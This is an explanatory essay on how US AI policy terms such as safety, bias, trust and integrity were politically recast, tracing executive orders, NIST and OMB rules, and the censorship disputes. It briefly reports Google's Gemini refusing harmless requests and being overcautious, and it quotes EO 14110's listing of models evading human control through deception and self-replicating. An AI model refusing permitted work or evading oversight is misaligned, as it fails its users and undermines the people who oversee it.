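# How the vocabulary of AI safety was politically recast, and what survived into law

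## What the contested words meant, and which parts of a legal text bind

Since 2019, American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has relied on a few terms taken from engineering, civil-rights law and the social media industry: safety, alignment, bias, integrity and trust. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used some of these terms in official documents. From 2023, opponents attacked the terms as cover for censorship, left-wing ideology or overregulation, and federal and state drafters began to replace, narrow or redefine them.

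Recoding is a change in what a policy word signals politically, whether or not its legal definition changes. A company that builds AI systems also has to watch its operative duties, which are the parts of a legal text that settle who must do what, by when and under what penalty. A duty can stay in force after the word that once headed it is dropped, or be removed while the word remains.

### Five words, each with several meanings

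Engineers had a working definition of safety long before anyone applied the word to chatbots. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes it from safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial electronics. A safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper then traces how the word's meaning widened in AI to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harms of the old kind, such as low mood in someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot. The British government's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among its "safety-relevant properties".

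Researchers did some of the stretching. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that humans could no longer control, while ethics researchers mostly started from harms that existing systems caused. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suspect that many safety researchers would accept defining AI safety as work to prevent or reduce harms from AI, but add that in practice the field often treats research that fits this definition as marginal.

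Social media companies had meanwhile used "safety" to mean protecting users from harassment and distressing posts, a sense in which the user's own experience matters. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The terminology of AI regulation* separates that experience from technical safety with the example of airport body scanners, which served the goal of safe flights but invaded passengers' privacy. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns things that may be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, from security, which concerns attackers. (Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both.) The Center added that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, and that this made the phrase partisan.

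Alignment is a newer term. In research it means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, but researchers disagree about whose intentions count. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the word can refer to alignment with one user or with the values of a whole society. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) identifies 32 papers that treat alignment as a set of safety constraints that also cover bias and ethics. Safety engineers object to combining alignment with safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that a system that does what its makers intend has met a requirement, which does not prove that it is safe. In political argument, "alignment" often means the values that a company builds into a model, which fits the broad research sense reasonably well but the narrow one poorly.

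Bias is the clearest case, because statisticians, civil-rights lawyers and political critics each use the word for a different fault. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over many samples and the true value, E[θ̂] − θ, and the term implies no moral judgment. In civil-rights law, bias means unlawful discrimination. This can be treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, or, under the theory of disparate impact, using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Political critics use the word to mean political slant.

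"Bias" can correctly refer to systematic statistical error, discrimination or political slant. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which applicants its managers would hire, and in the past the managers hired 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of equally qualified women. A model that predicts those same rates has no statistical bias, since it matches the record, but a lawyer would see evidence of discrimination in it. If the developer then moves both figures to 30 percent, the gap between the groups closes, but the predictions are now ten points too low for men and ten too high for women when compared with the record, and a critic can complain that the developer has imposed its own values. Statisticians can measure bias against a true value and lawyers can compare the two groups, but there is no agreed neutral point for measuring political slant.

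In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data without permission, which software can check by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with an earlier one. Social media companies used the word for teams that dealt with fake accounts, election interference and false stories. Information integrity, the reliability of the information people receive, is closer to this use, and AI policy of 2023 and 2024 treated it as something AI could damage. The two uses are easy to confuse because forged files and false stories both corrupt what people know. But software can't tell whether a story is true by checking a fingerprint, so somebody has to judge, and people who distrust the judge may well call the judgment censorship. Republicans have their own use for the word. In September 2026, the White House web page for *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order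 on AI, had a menu link to "Election Integrity".

Trust came into AI policy mainly through the phrase "trustworthy AI". *Trust Issues* (Probasco, Curlee and Toney 2024) found that policy documents and research literature agree on six ideas under that phrase: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The conference paper behind the report, also titled *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco 2024), describes broad agreement in how the documents use these terms. *AI Security Priorities* nonetheless lists "trustworthiness" among the words that lack a consistent definition. These findings can both be true if people agree on the headings but differ on what each one requires. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens 2024) is more critical. It calls the term contested and discusses it in the context of big technology companies' growing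 power and the fear that AI ethics lacks institutional backing. On social media, "trust and safety" is the department that removes posts and bans accounts, so anyone who had met the word "trust" there could take "trustworthy AI" to mean content moderation.

### Why vague words gather allies and then draw fire

Political scientists use the term "framing" for choosing words that emphasize some features of an issue over others. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", although the two phrases cover much the same programs.

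The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as democracy, are "essentially contested", meaning that people agree the thing is good but keep disagreeing, with reasons, about what it consists in. Pennanen's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021) traces the thesis and its aftermath. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* applies the related idea of a boundary object, a term loose enough that different communities can cooperate around it without agreeing on a definition. Its example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in which "safety" seems to range from civil rights and labor disruption to biosecurity.

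Such a coalition is vulnerable because its members all stand behind one word, and an opponent needs to discredit only its least popular meaning. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) partly blames AI researchers for letting "safety" drift towards alignment and speculation about future capabilities. Vice President JD Vance could then dismiss safety as "hand-wringing" while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

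Some critics of the broad usage had nonpartisan reasons. Fearnley and Habli cite the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the federal workplace safety agency also handling discrimination and layoffs. A regulator with such a broad mandate has too much to do, and nobody can tell when it has finished. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, by contrast, argued in *Science* that safe AI must include protection for rights and democracy, because companies and governments use unchecked technology at their expense. Fearnley and Habli also see a practical benefit in the broad concept, because it pushes developers to state which harms they have considered and for whom.

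Officials tried to define the contested words. Experts chose terms for the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* by asking whether each was essential to a risk-based approach and whether defining it would advance transatlantic cooperation.

### Which parts of a law bind

How much a vague word matters in law depends on where it appears in the text. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the parts of a federal bill. The long title comes before the words "Be it enacted" and never becomes law. The short title, which is the act's official name, does become law, but it imposes no duty and rarely helps judges resolve a dispute. In a 2008 opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia gave the full name of a statute that Congress had worded to spell PROTECT, then said the Court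 would call it "the Act."

Findings, statements of purpose and declarations of policy explain why Congress acted but seldom create rights or duties. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the "whereas" clauses in a congressional apology for the overthrow of the Kingdom of Hawaii could not block a sale of state land, because such clauses have no operative effect.

A court may still use a title or a purpose clause to choose between two plausible readings of ambiguous operative text. In 2007, the Supreme Court drew on the purpose clause of a credit-reporting law to hold that an "increase" in an insurance charge could include a customer's first quote. Congress can also give a policy statement force by ordering an agency to follow it, as it did in a 1940 transportation law. The Court later made that declared policy the "yardstick" for the agency's decisions. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's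 *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) discourages purpose statements that merely summarize a bill, because any mismatch with the operative text can lead to readings the drafters did not foresee.

Definitions have much more effect, because they control what a term means wherever they apply, even if its everyday meaning is different. A definition that uses "means" covers only what it lists, while one that uses "includes" can cover more. A legislature can therefore keep the word "safety" and confine it to a few kinds of disaster, or drop the word and cover the same disasters under another name. If it leaves a term undefined, whoever applies the law has to decide what the term means. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that the Act gives no clear basis for distinguishing an audit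 for demographic bias from an audit for a model's ability to copy itself. President Trump's order of September 2026 told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

In the operative provisions, "shall" requires an act, "may" permits it and "may not" forbids it. But Killion warns that a ban may fail to curtail the conduct if the law has no mechanism to enforce it. Many statutes also delegate the writing of detailed rules to an agency. Delegation makes vague words matter again, because if Congress tells an agency only to promote "safe" AI, the meaning of "safe" can change with the head of the agency.

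Governments also act through instruments much weaker than statutes. Roughly in order, from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Usually nobody, in law | The company stops keeping it |
| Agency memo | The officials it addresses | The agency issues another memo |
| Procurement clause | The vendor that signs the contract | The agency omits it from the next contract, or the parties amend the current one |
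| Executive order | Executive-branch agencies | The president, or a successor, signs another order |
| Regulation | The people and companies it covers | The agency makes a new rule, normally after public notice and comment and with reasons; Congress or a court can also strike it down |
| Statute | Whomever it names | Both houses pass a new act and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto; a court can also strike it down |

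This ranking by durability is rough because a signed contract can outlast the executive order that prompted its terms, and federal law can displace state statutes, which is called preemption. Durability also doesn't measure force, since a statute without a penalty may change less than a contract clause that can cause a vendor to lose its federal business.

### Before and after: the Department of War

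The House drafters ask anyone requesting a bill to decide whom the policy covers, who will carry it out, what happens if people ignore it and when it takes effect. Readers can use the same questions to test any change of wording, by comparing who must do what, by when and under what penalty in the old and new texts.

A renaming outside AI policy shows how the test works. On September 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14347, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). It allows the Secretary of Defense to use "Secretary of War" and "Department of War" as secondary titles in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. Under section 2(e), statutory references to the Department of Defense "shall remain controlling" until the law changes. The new duties are small and internal. Other agencies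 must accommodate the new titles as long as this causes no legal confusion. The secretary had 30 days to list the offices using them and 60 days to recommend how to make the change permanent. The order sets no penalty and creates no right to sue.

The order did not change the department's powers or its contractors' obligations to it. Within weeks, *The Department of War?* (2025), an explainer on Military.com, concluded that only Congress can replace a statutory title. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee likewise described the statutory references as legally binding until Congress changes them.

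A comparison of duties will miss some changes, because an agency can stop doing work that no text ever required of it. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that the new name "codifies governing intent". A few months earlier, the Center for AI Policy had written that the name was not worth debating as long as the institute kept working against both misuse and technical failure. The two positions are closer than they look. A new name can signal that an agency will drop work it was never required to do, but only what the agency does next can show whether it has.

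Congress may yet give the War title a statutory basis. On July 22, 2026, the House voted 216 to 212 to pass a defense bill that included the renaming (Freking 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). A Senate committee advanced its own version. In late October, the Pentagon's chief spokesman was still pressing Congress to keep the language in the final bill, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*. Both versions would treat references to the old titles in laws, regulations, maps and records as references to the new ones, which would carry over existing powers and duties without adding any. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a limited rollout would cost about $10 million and that a statutory renaming could cost hundreds of millions.

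## 2019 to 2023: "trustworthy AI" enters federal law

The first Trump administration made public trust an aim of federal AI policy. On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It mostly concerned research funding, data, training and foreign competition. But one of its five principles was to "foster public trust and confidence" in AI and protect privacy, civil liberties and the country's values, so that Americans could benefit fully from the technology. Another was to reduce barriers to "safe testing and deployment".

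The Trump administration wanted the public to trust AI so that people would adopt it. Trump gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, 180 days to write a plan for standards supporting "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had to advise agencies on regulating AI and let the public comment on a draft. The final version, memo M-21-06, covered AI outside government, but only agencies had to follow it.

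On December 3, 2020, a month after losing the election, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", which covered civilian agencies' own AI. The order set out nine principles (Federal Register, 2020). Among other things, agencies had to respect civil rights, use AI only where the benefits significantly outweighed the risks, and "ensure the safety, security, and resiliency of their AI applications". The order also required each agency to list its AI uses every year, publish the list as far as the law allowed, and check existing systems against the order. The agency then had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire any system that fell short. The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research, and AI inside ordinary products such as word processors.

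The White House's public summary, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, mentioned public trust alongside the prospect of using AI to cut outdated or duplicative regulations. The administration evidently saw no conflict between trustworthy AI and deregulation. Neither order contains the words "bias" or "fairness".

### Congress adds "bias" and "fairness"

Those words came from Congress, with votes from both parties. In the *AI in Government Act of 2020*, Congress told OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing "any discriminatory impact or bias" against groups that federal civil-rights law protects (U.S. Congress, 2020). Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, brought the bill to the House floor under suspension of the rules (Congressional Record, 2020). This procedure requires a two-thirds vote, so leaders normally reserve it for bills that both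 parties support. Trump signed the Act on December 27, 2020, as part of a large spending law (AI Law Wiki, *AI in Government Act of 2020*).

Five days later, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of a defense bill. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto with the required two-thirds vote in each house.

The Act's definition of artificial intelligence has lasted. *Definitions*, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), defines the term as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, builds a model from it, and uses the model to work out options. The definition sets no minimum size or level of danger, so a spam filter can qualify as easily as a frontier model. President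 Biden used it in his main AI order in 2023, and Trump used it in his own AI policy order in January 2025. It was a clear improvement on Order 13859, which defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", a definition that was workable for budgeting but not for regulation.

The Act also added a section on AI to NIST's statute, at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, that uses the words "safety", "fairness" and "bias". It gives NIST the mission of supporting standards "by which to test for bias in artificial intelligence training data and applications". NIST may also support research on "safety and robustness" and on documentation that includes "measures of fairness". The section gave NIST two years to start developing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The framework must supply common definitions for "aspects of trustworthiness", including "safety, privacy, security,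 robustness, fairness, bias, ethics" and several others.

Congress used all three words without defining them and left NIST to decide what they meant. The AI in Government Act ties bias to protected groups, but the NIST statute doesn't specify a kind of bias. NIST could study statistical error, discrimination or political slant under the same clause, and a new administration could change which one it studies without asking Congress. The NIST provision puts no duty on AI developers.

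The text has survived the change of administration. The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence*, as updated in April 2026, has the same wording. Congress has amended the section once, in 2022, to let NIST set up test facilities. What has run out is the authorization of money, about $391 million in all, which covered only the fiscal years 2021 to 2025. (Congress can still fund the work without a fresh authorization.)

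Two laws passed in 2022 extended the vocabulary. In August, Congress told NIST to support standards for "safe and trustworthy" AI, a phrase now in the U.S. Code beside the older "trustworthy". In December, it told OMB to consider the principles of Trump's Order 13960 when writing guidance for agencies, an instruction now in a note to the U.S. Code. Democrats then held the White House and both houses of Congress, but the law cited a Republican president's principles rather than setting out new ones.

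### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, NIST (2023) lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias managed

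The list follows the one in the statute fairly closely, but drops "ethics" and adds accountability. It covers only harmful bias, which developers are asked to manage rather than remove. This is consistent with the statistician's view that some bias in a model is harmless or unavoidable. NIST also warned that the characteristics need to be balanced against one another in each setting. For instance, a hospital may need data on race to check whether a diagnostic model works equally well for all patients, but a strict view of privacy would deny it that data.

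The second half of the framework sorts the work into four functions, which NIST calls "govern" (settle who is responsible), "map" (identify the context and the risks), "measure" and "manage". Congress had asked for a voluntary framework, so no company had to follow it, but within a year the Biden administration was building it into instructions to agencies. NIST has since begun revising the framework.

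### One title for eight goals

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, compared with six for Order 13859 and five for Order 13960. Its eight principles cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

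The title could cover that much because "trustworthy" already had a broad official meaning. "Safe" and "secure" fitted the testing of powerful models. "Trustworthy" could take in civil rights and data protection because fairness and privacy were on NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics. Biden's order links discrimination to trust in a passage that ends by describing what has to happen before "Americans trust AI" to advance equity and justice. Workers fit the title least well, and the order covers them under another adjective, "responsible", which it applies throughout to the development and use of AI.

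The parts differed greatly in legal force:

| Subject | Main instruction | What private companies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | The Commerce Department must require reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters | Report to the government |
| Civil rights | The Attorney General coordinates enforcement of existing law; the Labor Department writes guidance on hiring for federal contractors | Obey existing law |
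| Workers | The Labor Department publishes principles and best practices for employers | Nothing new; wage law still applied |
| Privacy | OMB reviews the personal data that agencies buy; NIST writes guidelines on protecting data | Nothing directly |
| Government use | OMB sets minimum practices for agencies | Whatever an agency wrote into a contract |

Much of the language was softer still. Biden "encouraged" the independent financial regulators to consider requiring checks for bias in lending models, and asked agency heads only to "consider" promoting the labor principles. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents at Georgetown University, classifies the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as applying mainly to government, which accurately describes most of it.

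### What frontier developers had to report

The exception was section 4.2. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defense. The duty fell on any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

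- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many targets
- evading human control through deception

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

A definition like that is hard to apply before training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. So Biden added a provisional test based on computing power, to hold until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. Developers had to report a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center with fast enough links, had to report its location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that limit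 would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. In practice it would take longer, because no training run gets full speed out of its chips.

Companies had to keep the government informed about their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Section 4.2 did not require a license, allow the government to block a release, set a penalty of its own, or order companies to run particular tests. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, a developer had to hand over results only from relevant tests it had chosen to conduct.

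The order's broad vocabulary also had little effect on this duty. Its definition of red-teaming mixes civil rights into safety testing by putting "harmful or discriminatory outputs" first among the flaws testers might look for. But the provisional list of results to report covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, not discrimination. NIST's later guidance could have widened the list, so a suspicious developer had some reason to worry, but nothing in section 4.2 required anyone to adjust a model's values or opinions.

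### The budget office sorts AI by safety and rights

In March 2024, OMB carried out the order's instructions on government use of AI by issuing memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies said they had by then completed everything due within 150 days of the order, according to Industrial Cyber's *White House issues policy on AI risk mitigation and benefits*. The memo created two categories of AI system, and a system could fall into both.

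AI was "safety-impacting" if its output led to an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. This covered much more than physical accidents, since well-being included harassment and mental health, and infrastructure included the integrity of elections. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization that had a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on civil rights or privacy, equal opportunity, or access to essential services.

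OMB also listed uses it presumed to fall into each category. Controlling a dam or a nuclear reactor was safety-impacting, while screening tenants or job applicants was rights-impacting. Medical diagnosis was on both lists. The first entry under rights was using AI for "blocking, removing, hiding, or limiting the reach of protected speech". In its main memo under Order 14110, OMB thus treated an agency's use of AI to suppress speech as a danger to rights, though critics would soon attack the order as an instrument of censorship.

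For systems in either category, agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices or stop using the AI. They had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the project evaluate it, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, reduce those that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, consult affected communities, tell people about decisions that went against them, and offer human review where practicable. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

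An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing on the ground that following it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. The memo did not cover AI in national security systems.

These requirements affected companies selling AI to the government indirectly, through the agencies. If an agency needed to assess training data that was unavailable, it had to ask the vendor for a description. The section on purchasing, however, consisted of nonbinding recommendations. It encouraged agencies to include red-team testing in contracts for generative AI, particularly for dual-use foundation models.

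### Whether the bundle mattered

Some evidence suggests that joining these subjects won allies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, in *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), commended OMB for its leadership on the draft memo. Upturn (2023), a civil-rights group, applauded the broad definition of "rights-impacting" systems and the duty to reduce disparate impact. Neither group would have had much reason to support an order that dealt only with weapons risks and computing clusters. Still, they were praising the memo's contents, and would probably have praised the same memo under a separate civil-rights order. The combined approach also didn't satisfy everyone it was meant to please. The ACLU warned that exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information might undermine the memo, and pointed out that the memo didn't cover state agencies, even when they received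 federal money.

The drawback was that everything depended on one order. Someone who disliked the passages on equity or disinformation had a reason to oppose all of it, including the reports on biological weapons tests, which had no necessary connection to either. A president who wanted to remove one part could revoke the authority for the whole order in a single line.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but the way he did it suggests that the title was not decisive. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the order was item (ggg), the 59th entry, in a list of Biden actions he revoked that day. He was clearing away his predecessor's program, and a better title would probably not have saved the order. Biden's last major AI order provides a rough test. Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025, had a title about American leadership in AI infrastructure and none of the contested words.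 Trump left it in place at first, then revoked it in July 2025 in his own order on data centers. Friendlier wording may have delayed the revocation by six months, but Trump also shared the order's aim of building more infrastructure, which could explain the delay just as well.

But an order can survive a change of party. Biden kept Trump's Order 13960 and gave the new chief AI officers responsibilities under it. He could do so because he agreed with what it required, and the same reasoning applies to the individual parts of Order 14110. Three days after revoking that order, Trump told his advisers to review the actions taken under it and identify any that conflicted with his policy. He told OMB to revise M-24-10 rather than abandon the subject, and the replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, still used the phrase "public trust"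 in its title. Trump would very likely have revoked Order 14110 as a whole under any name. The reporting duty might have had a better chance of surviving in a short, separate order with a national security title, because Trump would then have had to decide whether he objected to that duty in particular.

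## 2023 to 2024: trust, safety and information integrity are recast as censorship

The charge that Order 14110 was a tool of censorship grew out of an older dispute about social media. Large platforms employed "trust and safety" teams, and after the 2016 election several added teams for "election integrity" or "civic integrity". Much of their work was uncontroversial, such as reporting child sexual exploitation. In 2023, the American clearinghouse for such reports received about 36 million, nearly all from technology companies. But the teams also removed or labeled claims about vaccines and elections that they considered false.

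Many conservatives came to believe that the job titles concealed political judgments by the staff and pressure from the government. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave journalists internal records that included employees' exchanges with federal officials about moderation. Congressional Republicans then spent years collecting more. One result was the Senate Commerce Committee's report *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which committee chairman Ted Cruz of Texas released in autumn 2025. It concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created unanimously in 2018 to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. Around the 2020 election, CISA also passed complaints about particular posts to the platforms, a practice called "switchboarding".

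CISA's guide for election officials distinguished between misinformation (false, but not meant to harm), disinformation (deliberately misleading) and "malinformation", which it defined as "factual, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". The last definition is probably the committee's best evidence, because it allowed officials to treat a true statement as a threat.

Critics could also cite real mistakes. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made. The FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA have since favored a laboratory origin, though mostly with low confidence. In October 2020, Twitter blocked a New York Post story about the contents of Hunter Biden's laptop. The Justice Department later presented the laptop in court as authentic.

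There is also good evidence of pressure on the platforms. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee concluded in *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* that platforms had changed their policies because of pressure from the Biden White House, which had leverage because the companies had other business before it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressed the company to take down COVID-19 posts, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions had been Meta's own.

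The partisan version of the story fits the record less well. Trump was president during the 2020 election, and his appointee ran CISA. According to the Senate committee, CISA had handed its switchboarding to nonprofit partners by the 2022 election, when Biden was president.

### *Murthy v. Missouri* leaves the question open

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration over its pressure on platforms. In July 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred officials from many kinds of contact with the platforms, and an appeals court soon narrowed the order. On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the case, 6 to 3.

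The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would relieve. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions at issue. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often acted on their own judgment. Justice Samuel Alito, joined in dissent by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, considered the pressure plainly unconstitutional.

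The Court therefore never decided whether the government had censored anyone, and people on both sides have read too much into the result. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the ruling for letting officials tell platforms about misinformation campaigns that threaten public health and "election integrity" (*SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri*, 2024). The free-speech group FIRE complained that the justices had avoided the main issue, and pointed out that a few weeks earlier they had unanimously reaffirmed that government may not censor by coercing private parties. Officials may inform and persuade but not threaten, and *Murthy* did not settle which the Biden administration had done.

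The dispute has continued since. In July 2026, Masnick, a longtime critic of these cases, reported in *murthy v. missouri* that a lawsuit accusing disinformation researchers of taking part in censorship had been dismissed, and argued that the suit had itself suppressed speech while it lasted. Cruz has promised a JAWBONE Act, named after the slang for informal government pressure, which would let Americans sue over coercive censorship. Broadband Breakfast's *‘Jawboning’ Debate Resumes over Big Tech and Government Power* reports that at the hearing where Cruz announced the bill, Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, agreed that "jawboning is bad in all its instances" but cited Brendan Carr, Trump's communications regulator, as an example.

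### Andreessen and Gemini bring the charge to AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the argument to AI before most politicians did. In a June 2023 essay covered by Fortune (2023), he attacked the "thought police" who wanted AI to reflect their own values. He accepted that some content, such as child pornography, should be off limits, but argued that once any system of restriction exists, agencies and activists will demand that it cover more and more, as he thought had happened on social media. He expected the consequences to be worse with AI because he thought it was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

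In October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed Order 14110, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) listed "trust and safety", along with "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management", among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He objected there that such ideas held back progress, and named "speech control and thought control" as a separate enemy later in the text. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that he sat on the board of Meta, which had a large trust-and-safety workforce.

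By December 2024, Andreessen had merged the two complaints. He said that AI had been "a censorship machine from Day One" and that the people responsible used names like "trust and safety" to disguise what they did. His example was "black George Washington at Google". The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2024) reported his remarks approvingly.

He meant an episode from February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew America's founders, popes and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, and sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, described two faults. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But it had failed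 to exclude requests for which a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results "completely unacceptable".

Gemini gave critics a fault that anyone could see, which the social media cases had not. A developer had adjusted a model in the name of fairness, without telling users, and the model then produced historically false images. The episode is much weaker evidence of government censorship, because no federal rule required Google to make the adjustment. Google had signed a voluntary White House pledge in July 2023 that included research on avoiding harmful bias, but a promise to do research does not explain why Gemini depicted George Washington as Black. As a remedy, Google announced more testing before release, which safety researchers had already been asking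 for.

### Republicans take it up

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised that on his first day in office he would scrap Biden's AI order and outlaw using AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market institute, called the pledge an unsurprising backlash, but his own objection was that Biden had tried to make AI law by decree. Trump repealed the order in January 2025, MeriTalk reported.

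Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the case to Congress on July 31, 2024, when the committee was considering the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute. In his opening statement, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he mocked the idea of a bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change", or annihilating the human race. He suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He said rich AI companies exaggerated the danger of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and applauded the result. According to Transformer, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week.

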